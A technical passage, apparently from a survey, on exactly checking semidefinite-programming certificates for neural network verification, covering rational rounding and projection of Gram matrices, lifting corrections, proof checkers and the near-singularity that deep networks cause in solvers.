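The fractions in an exact LDLᵀ factorisation gain digits as the factorisation proceeds. Pivot j is the determinant of the leading j × j block of M divided by the determinant of the leading (j − 1) × (j − 1) block, and the determinant of a j × j integer matrix can have roughly j times as many digits as one entry. A single-precision weight has 24 significant bits and a double-precision multiplier has 53, so their product has up to 77. Suppose that putting all entries over a common denominator makes their numerators 100-bit integers. For a matrix with 1,000 rows, the last determinant can then have about 105,000 bits, or 31,600 decimal digits.

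The elimination performs about n³/6 updates, which is 170 million for 1,000 rows. If each update with numbers of this length took 100 microseconds, the factorisation would take nearly five hours, compared with well under a second in floating-point arithmetic. Doubling the number of rows multiplies the time by 16 to 32, depending on how the program multiplies long numbers. By the same estimate, the 403 × 403 matrix of the DeepSDP network with four hidden layers would take three to seven minutes. These are estimates rather than measurements, but they agree with Martin-Dorel and Roux's comparison, in which the rational tool fell behind on large problems because its fractions became so long.

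Shorter inputs help a little. Naceur, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Certified bounds on optimization problems in quantum theory*, note that one could use the solver's floating-point numbers directly as fractions, but they replace each with a nearby simpler fraction to remove meaningless trailing digits and keep numerators and denominators small. A network verifier can do this with the multipliers, which slightly weakens the bound, but not with the weights, because changing them changes the network.

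A checker can also avoid the elimination if M is positive definite with some margin. The certificate then includes an ordinary floating-point factor R of M − cI for a small c. The checker reads the entries of R as fractions, calculates M − RᵀR exactly and tests whether each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The difference is close to cI, so the test succeeds if c is well above the rounding errors in R. This is essentially a test from Domes and Neumaier, with fractions in place of directed rounding. The numbers stay at a few hundred bits, so the work should take seconds or minutes for 1,000 rows. The test can't prove a bound at which M is singular, but a verifier rarely needs the best possible bound.

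The shift in Rump's test is about 10⁻¹⁰ for a typical matrix with 1,000 rows, so a tighter bound is a weak reason to use fractions in a network verifier. A better reason is that an exact checker is simple, since its correctness doesn't depend on an error analysis or on how the processor rounds.

### Sums of squares must also satisfy equations

Most of the literature on exact certificates deals with sums of squares, where exactness is harder to get. The solver's Gram matrix X ⪰ 0 must satisfy p = zᵀXz, so each coefficient of the polynomial p gives an equation on the entries of X. If one of these equations is off by 10⁻⁹, X is a certificate for a different polynomial.

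Take p = 1 + x⁴ and z = (1, x, x²), and suppose that the solver returns

```
      ⎡   1       0     −0.333 ⎤
X  =  ⎢   0     0.667      0   ⎥
      ⎣ −0.333    0        1   ⎦
```

The coefficient of x² in zᵀXz is 0.667 − 2 × 0.333 = 0.001, but in p it is 0. Peyrl and Parrilo published the standard remedy in 2008. One rounds the entries of X to fractions and then projects, which means moving to the nearest matrix that satisfies the equations. Here nearest refers to the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the difference. The projection divides the error in each coefficient equally among the entries that contribute to it. Three entries contribute to x², so each goes down by 1/3000. The off-diagonal entries become −1/3, the middle one becomes 2/3, and the result is an exact identity:

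```
1 + x⁴ = (1 − x²/3)² + (2/3)x² + (8/9)x⁴
```

The projection repairs the equations but can make the matrix lose positive semidefiniteness. Its smallest eigenvalue can drop by at most the Frobenius norm of the correction, so the method is certain to work if the margin of X exceeds the combined size of the rounding and the projection. In the example, the margin is 0.667 and the correction has norm 0.0006. *From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations* (Zuo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the general result that if a polynomial has a positive definite Gram matrix, every numerical solution close enough to such a matrix can be turned into an exact rational proof.

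Keeping more digits when rounding reduces only part of the error. The rest comes from the solver, which stops at its own tolerance, so a margin of 10⁻⁹ may be too small no matter how carefully one rounds.

### When every solution is singular

If p is zero at some point x*, there is no margin. Any positive semidefinite Gram matrix X of p then satisfies zᵀXz = 0 at x*, which implies Xz = 0, so X is singular.

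The polynomial (x² − 1)² is zero at 1 and −1 and has just one positive semidefinite Gram matrix, with −1 in the off-diagonal corners and 0 in the middle. Suppose the solver returns −0.9999 and 0.0002 instead. The projection lowers all three entries by about 0.000133, which makes the corner entries about −1.0000333. The matrix now satisfies the equations exactly but has an eigenvalue of about −3.3×10⁻⁵, so it is not a valid certificate.

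One option is to change the problem. Shen and Zhong (2026), in *Explicit Separators for Consecutive Levels of Parrilo's Sum-of-Squares Hierarchy*, study matrices whose associated polynomials have zeros, and report that the method of Peyrl and Parrilo doesn't certify these directly. They add a small multiple of another matrix, such as 1/300 of the all-ones matrix, and get exact rational proofs for the sum. They can do this because they only need to exhibit some matrix with a certain property. A network verifier can't adjust the network in this way, but it can raise d.

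The alternative is to find the singular solution exactly. Kaltofen and colleagues added a Newton refinement before the rounding, and Zuo and colleagues use a version of it. They factorise the approximate Gram matrix to write p as an approximate sum of squares, then correct the coefficients inside the squares. A sum of squares is nonnegative for any coefficients, so only the equations remain to be solved. For example, (x² − 1)² can be written as a single square (a + bx²)², starting from a = 0.99 and b = −0.99. One step changes a to 1.00005 and the next to 1.0000000013, roughly doubling the number of correct digits each time. The exact values 1 and −1 are then easy to guess.

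When there are many coefficients, their rational values have to be guessed together. Zuo and colleagues drop the negligible pivots from an LDLᵀ factorisation and look for fractions with a common denominator that are close to all the entries of a vector. For (0.3333, 0.6667, 0.1667), these are 2/6, 4/6 and 1/6. Their procedure keeps the number of squares fixed, so the rounded matrix has the same rank as the approximate one.

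*Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (Henrion, Ibrahim and Magron, 2026) describes work on another approach, which first recovers the face of the solution, meaning the set of positive semidefinite matrices with the same zero directions. Within that face the solution has a margin again, so rounding and projection can succeed. This can give exact optimal solutions whose entries are irrational algebraic numbers such as √2.

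The single neuron shows how this would look for a network. At d = 1 the worst run is x = 1, y = 1, so the vector (1, 1, 1) has to be a zero direction of M. Writing out M(1, 1, 1)ᵀ = 0 gives

```
d − γ − 1/2 = 0,     γ − λ/2 = 0,     λ/2 − 1/2 = 0,
```

and the only solution is λ = 1, γ = 1/2, d = 1. A rough solver output is therefore enough to find the exact optimum, provided one can guess the worst run from it. In a larger network, the zero directions may not correspond to any run, as with the bound of 9/8 for the interval [−5, 1], and some problems have no rational solution at all. This is a lot of trouble to go to for the last few digits of a safety margin.

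### Absorbing the error into the bound

Recent methods accept a slightly weaker bound instead. Naceur and colleagues study limits on quantum systems, such as how strongly measurements on separated particles can be correlated. Their variables are noncommuting operators, but the proofs are again Gram matrices. They report that the solver's bound often lies on the wrong side of the true optimum, and they add a third step, called lifting, to rounding and projection.

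If the projected matrix has s rows and its smallest eigenvalue is at least −v, adding v to each diagonal entry makes it positive semidefinite, but the bound must then rise by v·s. This increase is enough when s − zᵀz can be written as a sum of squares plus terms that the constraints make nonnegative or zero. That is possible if the variables obey one of four common types of constraint, including xᵢ² ≤ 1 for each variable and Σxᵢ² ≤ 1 for all of them together.

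This is the correction vR² from the discussion of small violations, in the case where every entry of z lies in [−1, 1] and R² is the number of rows. Here, though, the result is a lifted certificate, which is again an exact algebraic identity that anyone can multiply out. Naceur and colleagues compute v using interval arithmetic of adjustable precision. More precision gives a smaller v but isn't necessary for correctness. On large problems, the factor s dominates the loss.

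If the projected matrix has a margin instead, they lower the bound. One of their formulas subtracts 1/(e₀ᵀX⁻¹e₀), where e₀ is the vector that selects the constant 1. This amount equals the last pivot when the constant comes last. For the single neuron at d = 1.01, it is 1/100, which lowers the bound to 1.

Henrion and colleagues avoid the eigenvalue computation. They round the factor of each Gram matrix instead of the matrix itself, since a product LLᵀ is positive semidefinite for any L. All the errors then end up in the equations, as a matrix E of leftovers. To absorb E they use a decomposition of the number 1, which for a box of n variables zᵢ in [−1, 1] and proofs of degree two reads

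```
1 = (1 + Σ zᵢ²)/(n + 1) + Σ (1 − zᵢ²)/(n + 1).
```

Adding ε times this identity adds ε/(n + 1) to each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix and to each box multiplier, and weakens the bound by ε. An ε of at least n + 1 times the Frobenius norm of E suffices. A checker can verify this inequality without a square root by squaring both sides.

Their smallest example proves that x ≥ −1 on [−1, 1]. The exact proof is

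```
x + 1 = ½(1 + x)² + ½(1 − x²).
```

If rounding turns the multiplier of 1 − x² into 0.4999, the remaining part, 0.5001 + x + 0.4999x², has a Gram matrix with diagonal entries 0.5001 and 0.4999 and off-diagonal entries 1/2. The determinant is −10⁻⁸, so the polynomial isn't a sum of squares. Taking ε = 2×10⁻⁸ adds 10⁻⁸ to both diagonal entries, which makes the determinant 10⁻¹⁶ and gives an exact proof that x ≥ −1 − 2×10⁻⁸. The main advantage of this method over plain rounding and projection is that it needs no margin in the solver's matrix.

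The loss depends on the constraints and on how they are written. For proofs of degree 2r, the amplification factor for a box is the number of monomials up to degree r, which is 66 for ten variables and r = 2. For a ball, Σzᵢ² ≤ 1, Henrion and colleagues reduce the factor to r + 1, which is 3 when r = 2. If a box is written only as the linear inequalities 1 − zᵢ ≥ 0 and 1 + zᵢ ≥ 0, no suitable decomposition of 1 exists at any degree. DeepSDP avoids this problem by writing its box constraints as quadratic inequalities.

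Henrion and colleagues also treat problems in which the unknown is a whole polynomial, for example an approximation used to compute a volume. With no single bound to weaken, they shift the polynomial in a direction that keeps the constraints satisfied and offsets ε. Network certificates don't need this shift because they have no equations to violate, so E is zero and only the violation of M has to be compensated for.

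### What a certificate file contains

Someone who wants to check a network certificate independently needs a file with

- the weights and biases exactly as stored, or a reference that identifies the network file beyond doubt;
- the input limits, the vector c and the bound d;
- the activation bounds, unless the checker calculates its own;
- the multipliers, each with the constraint it belongs to;
- possibly a factor R, if the checker uses the cheaper test.

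The checker should build M from the network itself and ignore any M in the file. It should not trust the file's activation bounds either, as the false proof of y ≤ 0.9 showed. Naceur and colleagues describe a related problem in branch-and-bound and other methods that use earlier bounds in later computations. If one early bound is only approximately right, every conclusion that depends on it is in doubt.

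The proof is small. The DeepSDP network with four hidden layers has more than 30,000 weights, but its 1,200 multipliers take about 10 kilobytes in double precision. A factor R has 81,406 entries and takes about 650 kilobytes.

A checker recalculates or verifies the activation bounds, tests the signs of the multipliers, builds M and tests whether it is positive semidefinite. Its users have to trust the integer arithmetic routine, the code that reads the network file and assigns each weight to its place, the compiler, the hardware, and the proof that the constraints and the S-procedure are right. They do not have to trust the solver. Proving the checker correct in a proof assistant can remove the need to trust some of the other items.

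### Checkers for other kinds of certificate

For neural networks, such checkers exist for linear certificates. Marabou is a complete verifier that splits on whether a neuron is on or off and solves a linear problem in each case. When it finds a network safe, it records a tree with a branch for each case and a vector at the end of every branch. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a program that checks these trees in Imandra, a programming language and proof assistant (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*). The program uses exact arithmetic, and they proved in Imandra that if it accepts a tree, the verification query has no solution.

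Their running example is the network

```
y = 2f₂ − f₁,     f₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂),     f₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),
```

with both inputs in [0, 1], and the question is whether y can lie between 4 and 5. In the branch where the second neuron is off, f₂ ≤ 0. Adding the equation 2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0 to nonnegative multiples of the limits gives

```
(2f₂ − f₁ − y) + 2(−f₂) + f₁ + (y − 4) = −4.
```

A real run in this branch would make the left side nonnegative, so no such run exists. By Farkas' lemma, every infeasible system of linear inequalities has a proof of this form.

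The certificate lists only the multipliers of the equations, and the checker works out from them which bounds to add so that all variables cancel. A slightly wrong multiplier therefore still gives a valid proof, as long as the final constant is negative. Network matrix inequalities are easy to check for the same reason.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes a different format for linear certificates. The file lists a nonnegative fraction as the weight for each inequality, and the checker tests that the weighted sum of the left sides is exactly zero and that of the right sides is negative. For example, adding z₁ ≤ 1/8, z₂ ≤ 1/8 and −z₁ − z₂ ≤ −1/3 with weights of 1 gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −1/12. Because the left sides must sum to exactly zero, rounded solver output usually fails this test, and someone must first convert it to suitable fractions.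 However, Gokavarapu shows that the proofs can be short, because an infeasible system with k variables always has a certificate with at most k + 1 nonzero weights, however many inequalities it contains. The worked examples have only one or two ReLUs, so they show that the format works but give little evidence about speed.

Desmartin and colleagues timed their checker on queries about a collision-avoidance network with 137 ReLUs and a robot controller with 32, keeping the 456 queries whose proofs were smaller than 5 megabytes. The checker accepted all of them. It took 25 to 27 seconds on average, compared with less than 6 seconds for Marabou to find the proof and at most 0.03 seconds for Marabou's own unverified checker. They suspect that part of the slowdown comes from storing vectors as lists, which are convenient for proofs but slow to access. They also had to switch off some of Marabou's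 shortcuts for tightening bounds, because Farkas' lemma doesn't cover these directly. Their theorem is about the query, so it doesn't cover the conversion of a network file into a query, including the initial limits on the hidden neurons.

Checkers for semidefinite certificates come mostly from work on polynomial problems. Shen and Zhong publish rational Gram matrices with a short standalone program that verifies them in integer arithmetic. They also publish exact certificates that no Gram matrix exists, in the form of rational matrices on the moment side. A network verifier could use such certificates to show that a proof attempt failed because the relaxation is too weak for the claim, rather than because of a solver error.

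Zuo and colleagues produce a proof in Lean, another proof assistant. A language model they trained for this proposes an approximate sum of squares. They refine it, convert it to fractions and pass it to Lean, which checks that the two sides of the identity agree and that a sum of squares with positive coefficients is nonnegative. A bad proposal can make the method fail, but it can't lead to a false theorem. On 522 polynomial inequalities, the success rate within one hour was 44% for three variables and 12% for ten. The computer algebra system Maple and the solver Z3 each solved 98% of the problems with three variables, though neither produces a Lean proof for them.

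None of these works describes a comparable checker for DeepSDP-type matrix inequalities. ValidSDP comes closest, but it also lacks a verified construction of M. Using Lean tactics to expand both sides of an identity probably wouldn't scale. A degree-four polynomial in ten variables has a Gram matrix with 66 rows, while the identity for the 403 × 403 matrix has up to 81,406 terms in 402 variables. A checking function that is proved correct once and then run, as in ValidSDP and the Imandra checker, looks more promising.

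## Why do tight bounds and deep networks produce near-singular matrices and solver warnings?

Rump's test needs the smallest eigenvalue of M to be sufficiently above zero, but solvers tend to return matrices whose smallest eigenvalue is very close to zero. This is partly unavoidable, because M is singular at the best possible bound for any network. Deep networks can also cause a separate problem for the solver, because the feasible set of the moment problem can have little or no interior.

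### A tight bound leaves no margin

Suppose M ⪰ 0 proves cᵀf(x) ≤ d, and some allowed input attains the bound. At that input, the slack d − cᵀf(x) is zero. The slack is also the sum of zᵀMz and other nonnegative terms, so every term must be zero, including zᵀMz. Since M is positive semidefinite, zᵀMz = 0 implies Mz = 0, so M has a zero eigenvalue, as the single neuron's M did in the direction (1, 1, 1).

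If several runs attain the bound, M can have more than one zero eigenvalue. For example, every x in [−1, 0] attains the lower bound of 0 on the neuron's output. The corresponding vectors (1, x, 0) span a plane, so M has at least two zero eigenvalues. For the certificate y = y² + y(1 − y), M has exactly two.

By the same argument, if M has a margin m, meaning its smallest eigenvalue is m, then d must exceed the true maximum by at least m‖z‖², where z is the worst run. For the single neuron, this gap is at least 3m. For a network whose squared activations in the worst run sum to 25,000, a margin of 10⁻⁸ puts d at least 2.5×10⁻⁴ above the true maximum.

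A loose relaxation makes M more singular. Let G be an optimal matrix on the moment side, with the same objective value as the certificate. Then the entrywise products of M and G sum to zero, and because both matrices are positive semidefinite, MG = 0. M therefore has at least as many zero eigenvalues as the rank of G. Azuma and colleagues note that the relaxation is exact if and only if the moment side has an optimal solution of rank one. Otherwise, every optimal G has rank two or more, so M has at least two zero eigenvalues. For the interval [−5, 1], where the best provable bound is 9/8, the form zᵀMz is the single square ½(y − x/2 − 1)², so M has eigenvalues 0, 0 and 9/8.

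For any network, a verifier can gain a margin by increasing the multipliers on the activation bounds and then raising d until M is positive definite. The certificate side is therefore always strictly feasible.

### When the moment side runs out of room

An interior-point solver also keeps its moment matrix G positive definite. This works well if some positive definite G satisfies all the constraints, but Ueda and colleagues found that deep networks tend to have no such G. They call this interior-point vanishing.

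One explanation is neurons that never switch on. If a neuron's proven upper bound u is 0, the constraint y(u − y) ≥ 0 becomes −y² ≥ 0, so the y² entry of G is zero. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has only zeros in that row, so G is singular.

This proof requires u to be exactly 0, and Ueda and colleagues remove all such neurons before building the problem. They point out that no fast method finds every inactive neuron, which is true. But a neuron that the method misses has u > 0, and the proof doesn't cover it. Take a neuron whose input lies in [−3, −1], so that its output is always 0, and suppose that the verifier has no upper bound for it. Then

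```
      ⎡   1     −1.75    0.05 ⎤
G  =  ⎢ −1.75    3.9     0.2  ⎥      (order 1, x, y)
      ⎣  0.05    0.2     0.2  ⎦
```

satisfies the box and ReLU constraints and is positive definite. The relaxation allows outputs of up to 1/8 that the real neuron never produces, and these leave the solver some room.

When u is small but positive, G can be nonsingular, but its smallest eigenvalue must be small. The constraint limits the y² entry to at most u², and the smallest eigenvalue can't exceed any diagonal entry, so it is at most 10⁻⁶ when u = 10⁻³. A narrow range has the same effect on an active neuron. If the neuron's output lies in [l, u], the smallest eigenvalue is at most ((u − l)/2)², however large l and u are. An input pixel that can change by up to 0.01 in either direction limits it to 10⁻⁴.

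Ueda and colleagues also prove a limit that depends on the weights. A neuron with weights w and bias b receives s = wᵀx + b. The ReLU equation makes the y² entry of G equal to the ys entry, from which it follows that y² is at most s². If T limits the sum of the squares in the previous layer, then

```
smallest eigenvalue of G  ≤  (1 + T) · (b² + ‖w‖²).
```

A single neuron with tiny weights and a tiny bias is enough to make every feasible G nearly singular.

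### What the depth experiment measured

To measure directly how much room the constraints leave, Ueda and colleagues solved a second semidefinite program, which finds the largest λ for which some feasible G has eigenvalues that are all at least λ. The original problem is strictly feasible exactly when λ is positive. They trained networks with 20 neurons per layer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), shrinking the images to 5 × 5 pixels to reduce computation. For each depth and image collection, five networks and ten images gave 50 problems. They used SDPA-GMP, a version of the solver SDPA, with 512-bit numbers (about 154 decimal digits). The last column gives results for a variant without the ReLU equations.

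| Layers | MNIST: solved | MNIST: average λ | Fashion: solved | Fashion: average λ | Average λ without ReLU equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 2.1×10⁻⁵ | 100% | 5.8×10⁻⁵ | 7.2×10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 98% | 1.7×10⁻⁶ | 100% | 4.9×10⁻⁶ | 5.5×10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 98% | 8.1×10⁻⁸ | 98% | 1.6×10⁻⁷ | 1.6×10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | 98% | 3.5×10⁻⁹ | 94% | 5.0×10⁻⁹ | 3.8×10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 18% | −4.1×10⁻¹⁰ | 26% | −2.6×10⁻¹⁰ | 9.9×10⁻¹¹ |
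| 12 | 2% | −8.3×10⁻¹⁰ | 4% | −6.9×10⁻¹⁰ | 8.9×10⁻¹³ |
| 16 | 0% | −1.2×10⁻⁹ | 0% | −9.4×10⁻¹⁰ | 6.4×10⁻¹⁶ |

The room clearly shrinks with depth, but the experiment doesn't show that it vanishes. Every real run gives a feasible G with λ = 0, so the true λ is never negative, and the negative averages are numerical errors, as Ueda and colleagues say. Between two and eight layers, the MNIST average falls by a factor of 12 to 23 for every two layers. One more such step would give roughly 1.5×10⁻¹⁰ at ten layers, which errors of 4×10⁻¹⁰ would hide. In the variant without ReLU equations the average stays positive at every depth, which suggests steady shrinking rather than a sudden loss. (The averages at 16 layers are hard to interpret, since they are supposed to cover only solved problems and there were none.)

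Rounding in 512-bit arithmetic can't cause errors of 10⁻¹⁰ in a problem of this size unless the problem is extremely ill-conditioned. The solver's stopping tolerance is a more likely cause, and a stricter tolerance might show whether λ is zero or just very small, though the difference hardly matters in double precision.

Narrowing ranges may explain the trend. If each layer halved the narrowest range, λ would fall at least fourfold per layer, close to the measured rate. This is a guess, because Ueda and colleagues don't report the ranges. The limit from small weights doesn't explain the trend, because λ = 3.5×10⁻⁹ would require a neuron whose weights and bias have a combined norm below 6×10⁻⁵, which would be unusual in a trained network.

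They also tested four networks from earlier verification work on one problem each, using ordinary SDPA in double precision. Each network had 100 neurons per layer. The three two-layer networks gave 1.1×10⁻⁴, 5.3×10⁻⁵ and −1.3×10⁻⁵, and the nine-layer network gave −1.8×10⁻⁴. Since the true values can't be negative, the error in the last result is larger than either positive result, so this test adds little evidence.

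### What happens to the multipliers

When the moment side is not strictly feasible, the certificate side may have no optimal solution. In the binary optimisation problems of *Exact Convex Reformulations of Binary Quadratic Programs from Facially Reduced Semidefinite Relaxations* (2026), for example, the existence of optimal multipliers is "not automatic" for this reason.

The inactive neuron on [−3, −1] shows how this happens. With u = 0 and a multiplier t on the constraint −y² ≥ 0, the certificate for y ≤ d is

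```
d − y = (d − y + t·y²) + t·(−y²),
```

and the first bracket is a positive semidefinite form exactly when 4dt ≥ 1. Any d > 0 has a proof, but it requires t ≥ 1/(4d). For d = 10⁻⁹, t must be at least 2.5×10⁸. No multipliers prove y ≤ 0, even if the verifier also uses the box and ReLU constraints, so a solver that minimises d pushes t towards infinity. With a bound u > 0 the optimum exists, at t = 1/u and d = u, but t is large when u is small.

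More generally, let G be a feasible moment matrix with smallest eigenvalue λ. The S-procedure identity, applied to G, gives

```
trace(M)  ≤  (d − objective value of G) / λ.
```

A large λ on the moment side therefore keeps the trace of M small. With the average λ at eight layers, 3.5×10⁻⁹, and a numerator of 1, the inequality allows a trace of 2.8×10⁸. For a matrix with 186 rows and this trace, the shift in Rump's test is 6×10⁻⁶, hundreds of times a typical solver violation. This is the worst case the inequality allows, so the actual shift may be smaller, and rescaling M can reduce it.

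In exact arithmetic, these problems have no gap between the primal and dual optimal values, because the certificate side is strictly feasible. Ueda and colleagues suggest that such a gap may prevent the solver from recognising an optimum, but their own proofs that the feasible moment matrices are bounded also rule it out in exact arithmetic. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar result for relaxations that don't use semidefinite programming. Bounds fixed in advance can force a neuron onto the edge of its constraint, so strict feasibility fails, but the optimal values still agree.

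Small errors on the moment side can also cause larger errors in the objective. The inactive neuron has a y² entry of exactly 0. If this entry reaches 10⁻⁸ in the solver's solution, G may contain y = 10⁻⁴, because a positive semidefinite G requires only that the square of y not exceed the y² entry. The reported optimum can then be wrong by 10⁻⁴, although every constraint holds to within 10⁻⁸.

### Five remedies

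Ueda and colleagues tested five changes to the problem:

- ε-SDP lets each ReLU equation fail by up to 0.01.
- LeakySDP allows slightly negative outputs when a neuron's input is negative.
- B-Remove drops the activation bounds of the hidden layers.
- D-Scale divides each variable by its upper bound.
- W-Scale rescales the weights of each layer so that no neuron's weights are too small.

They compared these with two earlier methods: SDP-IP, the original semidefinite verifier, and LayerSDP, which exploits the layer structure and adds linear constraints. This time they used full 28 × 28 MNIST images and the SDPA solver in double precision. For networks with up to six layers, every method solved at least 98% of the 50 problems at each depth.

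| Method | 8 layers | 10 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Remove | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| ε-SDP | 100% | 100% | 78% | 24% |
| SDP-IP (earlier) | 98% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| D-Scale | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| W-Scale | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| LeakySDP | 82% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| LayerSDP (earlier) | 82% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

"Solved" here means that the two objective values differ by less than 10⁻⁶. This is a reasonable way to compare solver performance, but it doesn't prove that a certificate is valid. Both values can belong to solutions that violate their constraints, and the criterion doesn't involve the eigenvalues of M. A solved problem also doesn't guarantee a verified image, because the bound may be too weak to prove the label safe. Some unsolved problems may still yield usable proofs, since a valid certificate doesn't have to be optimal.

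ε-SDP discourages large multipliers. On the certificate side, its bound is d plus 0.01 times the sum of the absolute values of the ReLU multipliers. Ueda and colleagues report a relatively high loss of accuracy for it, but a verifier can avoid part of this loss. The true network satisfies the ReLU equations exactly, so the same multipliers prove the bound d without the penalty. For the single neuron on [−1, 1], ε-SDP reports a bound of 1.0099, but its multipliers prove 1.0001.

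LeakySDP hardly changes the problem. On the certificate side, it mainly requires the ReLU multipliers to be nonnegative. Without hidden-layer bounds they already are, because each one is a diagonal entry of M. This may be why LeakySDP loses little accuracy but also helps little.

B-Remove is the simplest and most successful remedy. Ueda and colleagues conclude that hidden-layer bounds harm feasibility and contribute little to accuracy. However, their accuracy comparison averages only over problems that every method solved, and LayerSDP solved 2% of the problems at ten layers and none at greater depths. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about accuracy at the depths where B-Remove is needed. The bounds can also tighten the result, as they did for the single neuron on [−5, 1].

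### Dropping the bounds without losing the repair

A verifier can leave the hidden-layer bounds out of the semidefinite program and still use them afterwards to repair the violation with the correction vR², which needs a limit on every activation. The bounds hold for the network whether or not the solver uses them, and Ueda and colleagues compute them anyway to find inactive neurons.

If no hidden-layer bounds are available, the paper's trace recursion provides a limit from the input box and the weights alone. Let W̃ᵢ be the weight matrix of layer i with the bias vector as an extra column. Then the squares of the activations in each layer add up to at most

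```
T₀ = (‖x̄‖ + ρ√n₀)²,     Tᵢ₊₁ = (1 + Tᵢ) · ‖W̃ᵢ‖²,     R² ≤ 1 + T₀ + T₁ + … ,
```

where x̄ is the centre of the input box, ρ is its half-width and n₀ is the number of inputs. Ueda and colleagues use the Frobenius norm. The largest singular value also works and is never larger, because a ReLU's output is never larger in absolute value than its input.

A network with two inputs in [−1, 1] has T₀ = 2. With four hidden layers, if every W̃ᵢ has a Frobenius norm of 5, R² is about 1.2 million, and a violation of 10⁻⁸ loosens the bound by 0.012. If the largest singular values are 2, R² is 1,131 and the same violation loosens the bound by 1.1×10⁻⁵. With 16 layers and the same singular values, R² is 1.9×10¹⁰ and the bound loosens by 190. The recursion is therefore a fallback for shallow networks, and the repair needs proper activation bounds for deep ones.

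### What a warning means

Near an optimum, M and G both approach singular matrices, and the linear system the solver solves at each iteration becomes ill-conditioned. This happens early if the constraints already keep G close to singular. The computed search directions become inaccurate and point out of the positive definite region, so the solver has to take shorter and shorter steps to stay inside it.

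Eventually the solver stops and reports something like "numerical problems". A status of "unknown" means that the final solution passed neither the optimality tests nor the infeasibility tests. These messages describe the search and don't show whether the multipliers form a valid proof.

Suppose the solver stalls on the inactive neuron with u = 0 and returns t = 1,000 and d = 0.0003. The optimal value is 0, so the gap of 3×10⁻⁴ is far too large for the solver to report "optimal". But 4dt = 1.2 > 1, so the multipliers are still a correct proof that y ≤ 0.0003. In contrast, the invented output with d = 0.9999999995 is a false claim that the solver could return without any warning. A verifier should therefore run the rigorous check on any multipliers it gets.

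This check is needed whichever solver is used. Ueda and colleagues decided against MOSEK after seeing equations on the moment side fail by a reported "10e-6". They also noticed a parameter that may permit negative eigenvalues. They preferred SDPA because its source code shows that it strictly enforces positive semidefiniteness. But SDPA enforces this only for its own matrices, not for the M that a verifier rebuilds.

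### Scaling and higher precision

Ueda and colleagues tried two scaling methods, and neither helped much. Scaling can only make the numbers easier to handle. It can't create strict feasibility in exact arithmetic, because multiplying G on both sides by a positive diagonal matrix doesn't change whether G is positive definite or singular.

D-Scale divides each variable by its upper bound but doesn't centre it. If a neuron's output lies between 9.9 and 10.1, dividing by 10.1 still leaves a range of about 0.02, which limits the smallest eigenvalue to at most 10⁻⁴. Subtracting 10 and dividing by 0.1 would give the range [−1, 1]. If narrow ranges are the main cause of the numerical problems, this should help more than D-Scale, but Ueda and colleagues didn't test it.

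Scaling must also leave the network unchanged. As printed, W-Scale divides the weights and bias of each hidden layer by that layer's own factor. But a later layer's bias must also be divided by the factors of all earlier layers, because those factors have already scaled the layer's inputs. The formula is therefore correct only when the biases of the later layers are zero. Dividing by a number that isn't a power of two also rounds the weights, so the certificate would describe a slightly different network. A verifier can avoid both problems by scaling only inside the solver and checking the multipliers against the original weights.

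Higher precision reduces the rounding errors in each iteration, but software arithmetic is slow, which is why Ueda and colleagues had to shrink their images. Higher precision also can't help when the set of valid solutions has no interior. *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach* (Monniaux, 2009) shows this with examples from program verification, where the goal is to prove that a set of polynomial inequalities has no solution. The proof is a set of multipliers that turns the inequalities into the contradiction −1 ≥ 0.

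Monniaux starts with the contradictory inequalities y² ≥ 2 and y⁴ ≤ 1. When y is replaced by 3a + b + 1, the search for a proof has three unknowns, and all its solutions lie on the plane 9α₁ − α₂ = 10. One of them is (2, 8, 79). SDPA and another solver, DSDP, both stop "due to small steps". After he substitutes the equation of the plane, the solution set has an interior and numerical solving works. In general, finding the plane can be as hard as solving the problem exactly, so he concludes that the approach is impractical.

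That conclusion doesn't apply to network certificates, because a network verifier can raise d until M has a margin, whereas Monniaux needs to prove a fixed statement. The resulting bound may be too weak for the claim, but the solution doesn't have to lie exactly on a plane.

### Facial reduction

Facial reduction directly addresses the loss of strict feasibility. For the inactive neuron with u = 0, every feasible G has a zero row for y, so the solver can delete that row and work with a smaller matrix. Removing inactive neurons before building the problem is a manual form of facial reduction.

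Facial reduction, the general method, relies on a theorem that *A Primal Approach to Facial Reduction for SDP Relaxations of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reviews. For a problem in standard form, strict feasibility fails exactly when some combination of the constraints gives a nonzero matrix W ⪰ 0 with GW = 0 for every feasible G. In the example, W has a 1 in the y² position and zeros elsewhere. The verifier can add any multiple of W to M without changing d, so the multipliers can grow without limit. Facial reduction finds such a W, restricts G to the null space of W, and repeats.

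Ueda and colleagues didn't try facial reduction, arguing that it doesn't always achieve strict feasibility and that each step requires another semidefinite program, which may itself be unstable. The second objection is serious. As for the first, *Affine Facial Reduction for Semidefinite Relaxations of Binary and Mixed-Binary Optimization Problems* (2024) states that repeating the step until no further W exists does restore strict feasibility, at least in exact arithmetic, but that strict feasibility alone doesn't guarantee numerical stability. If the room inside the feasible set is tiny but not zero in deep networks, as the depth experiment suggests, no W exists and facial reduction does nothing.

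A verifier also has to prove that each reduction is valid. If V is a matrix whose columns span the remaining directions, the certificate needs only VᵀMV ⪰ 0, provided the vector z of every real run lies in that span. If a solver finds W only approximately, the verifier may delete a neuron that can actually output 10⁻⁶. The proof then describes a network without that neuron, and a later layer with large weights may magnify the difference.

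### Problems with only irrational solutions

In the most extreme cases, even exact fractions can't express a solution. The two conditions

```
⎡ 1  x ⎤               ⎡ 2x  2 ⎤
⎣ x  2 ⎦  ⪰ 0    and   ⎣ 2   x ⎦  ⪰ 0
```

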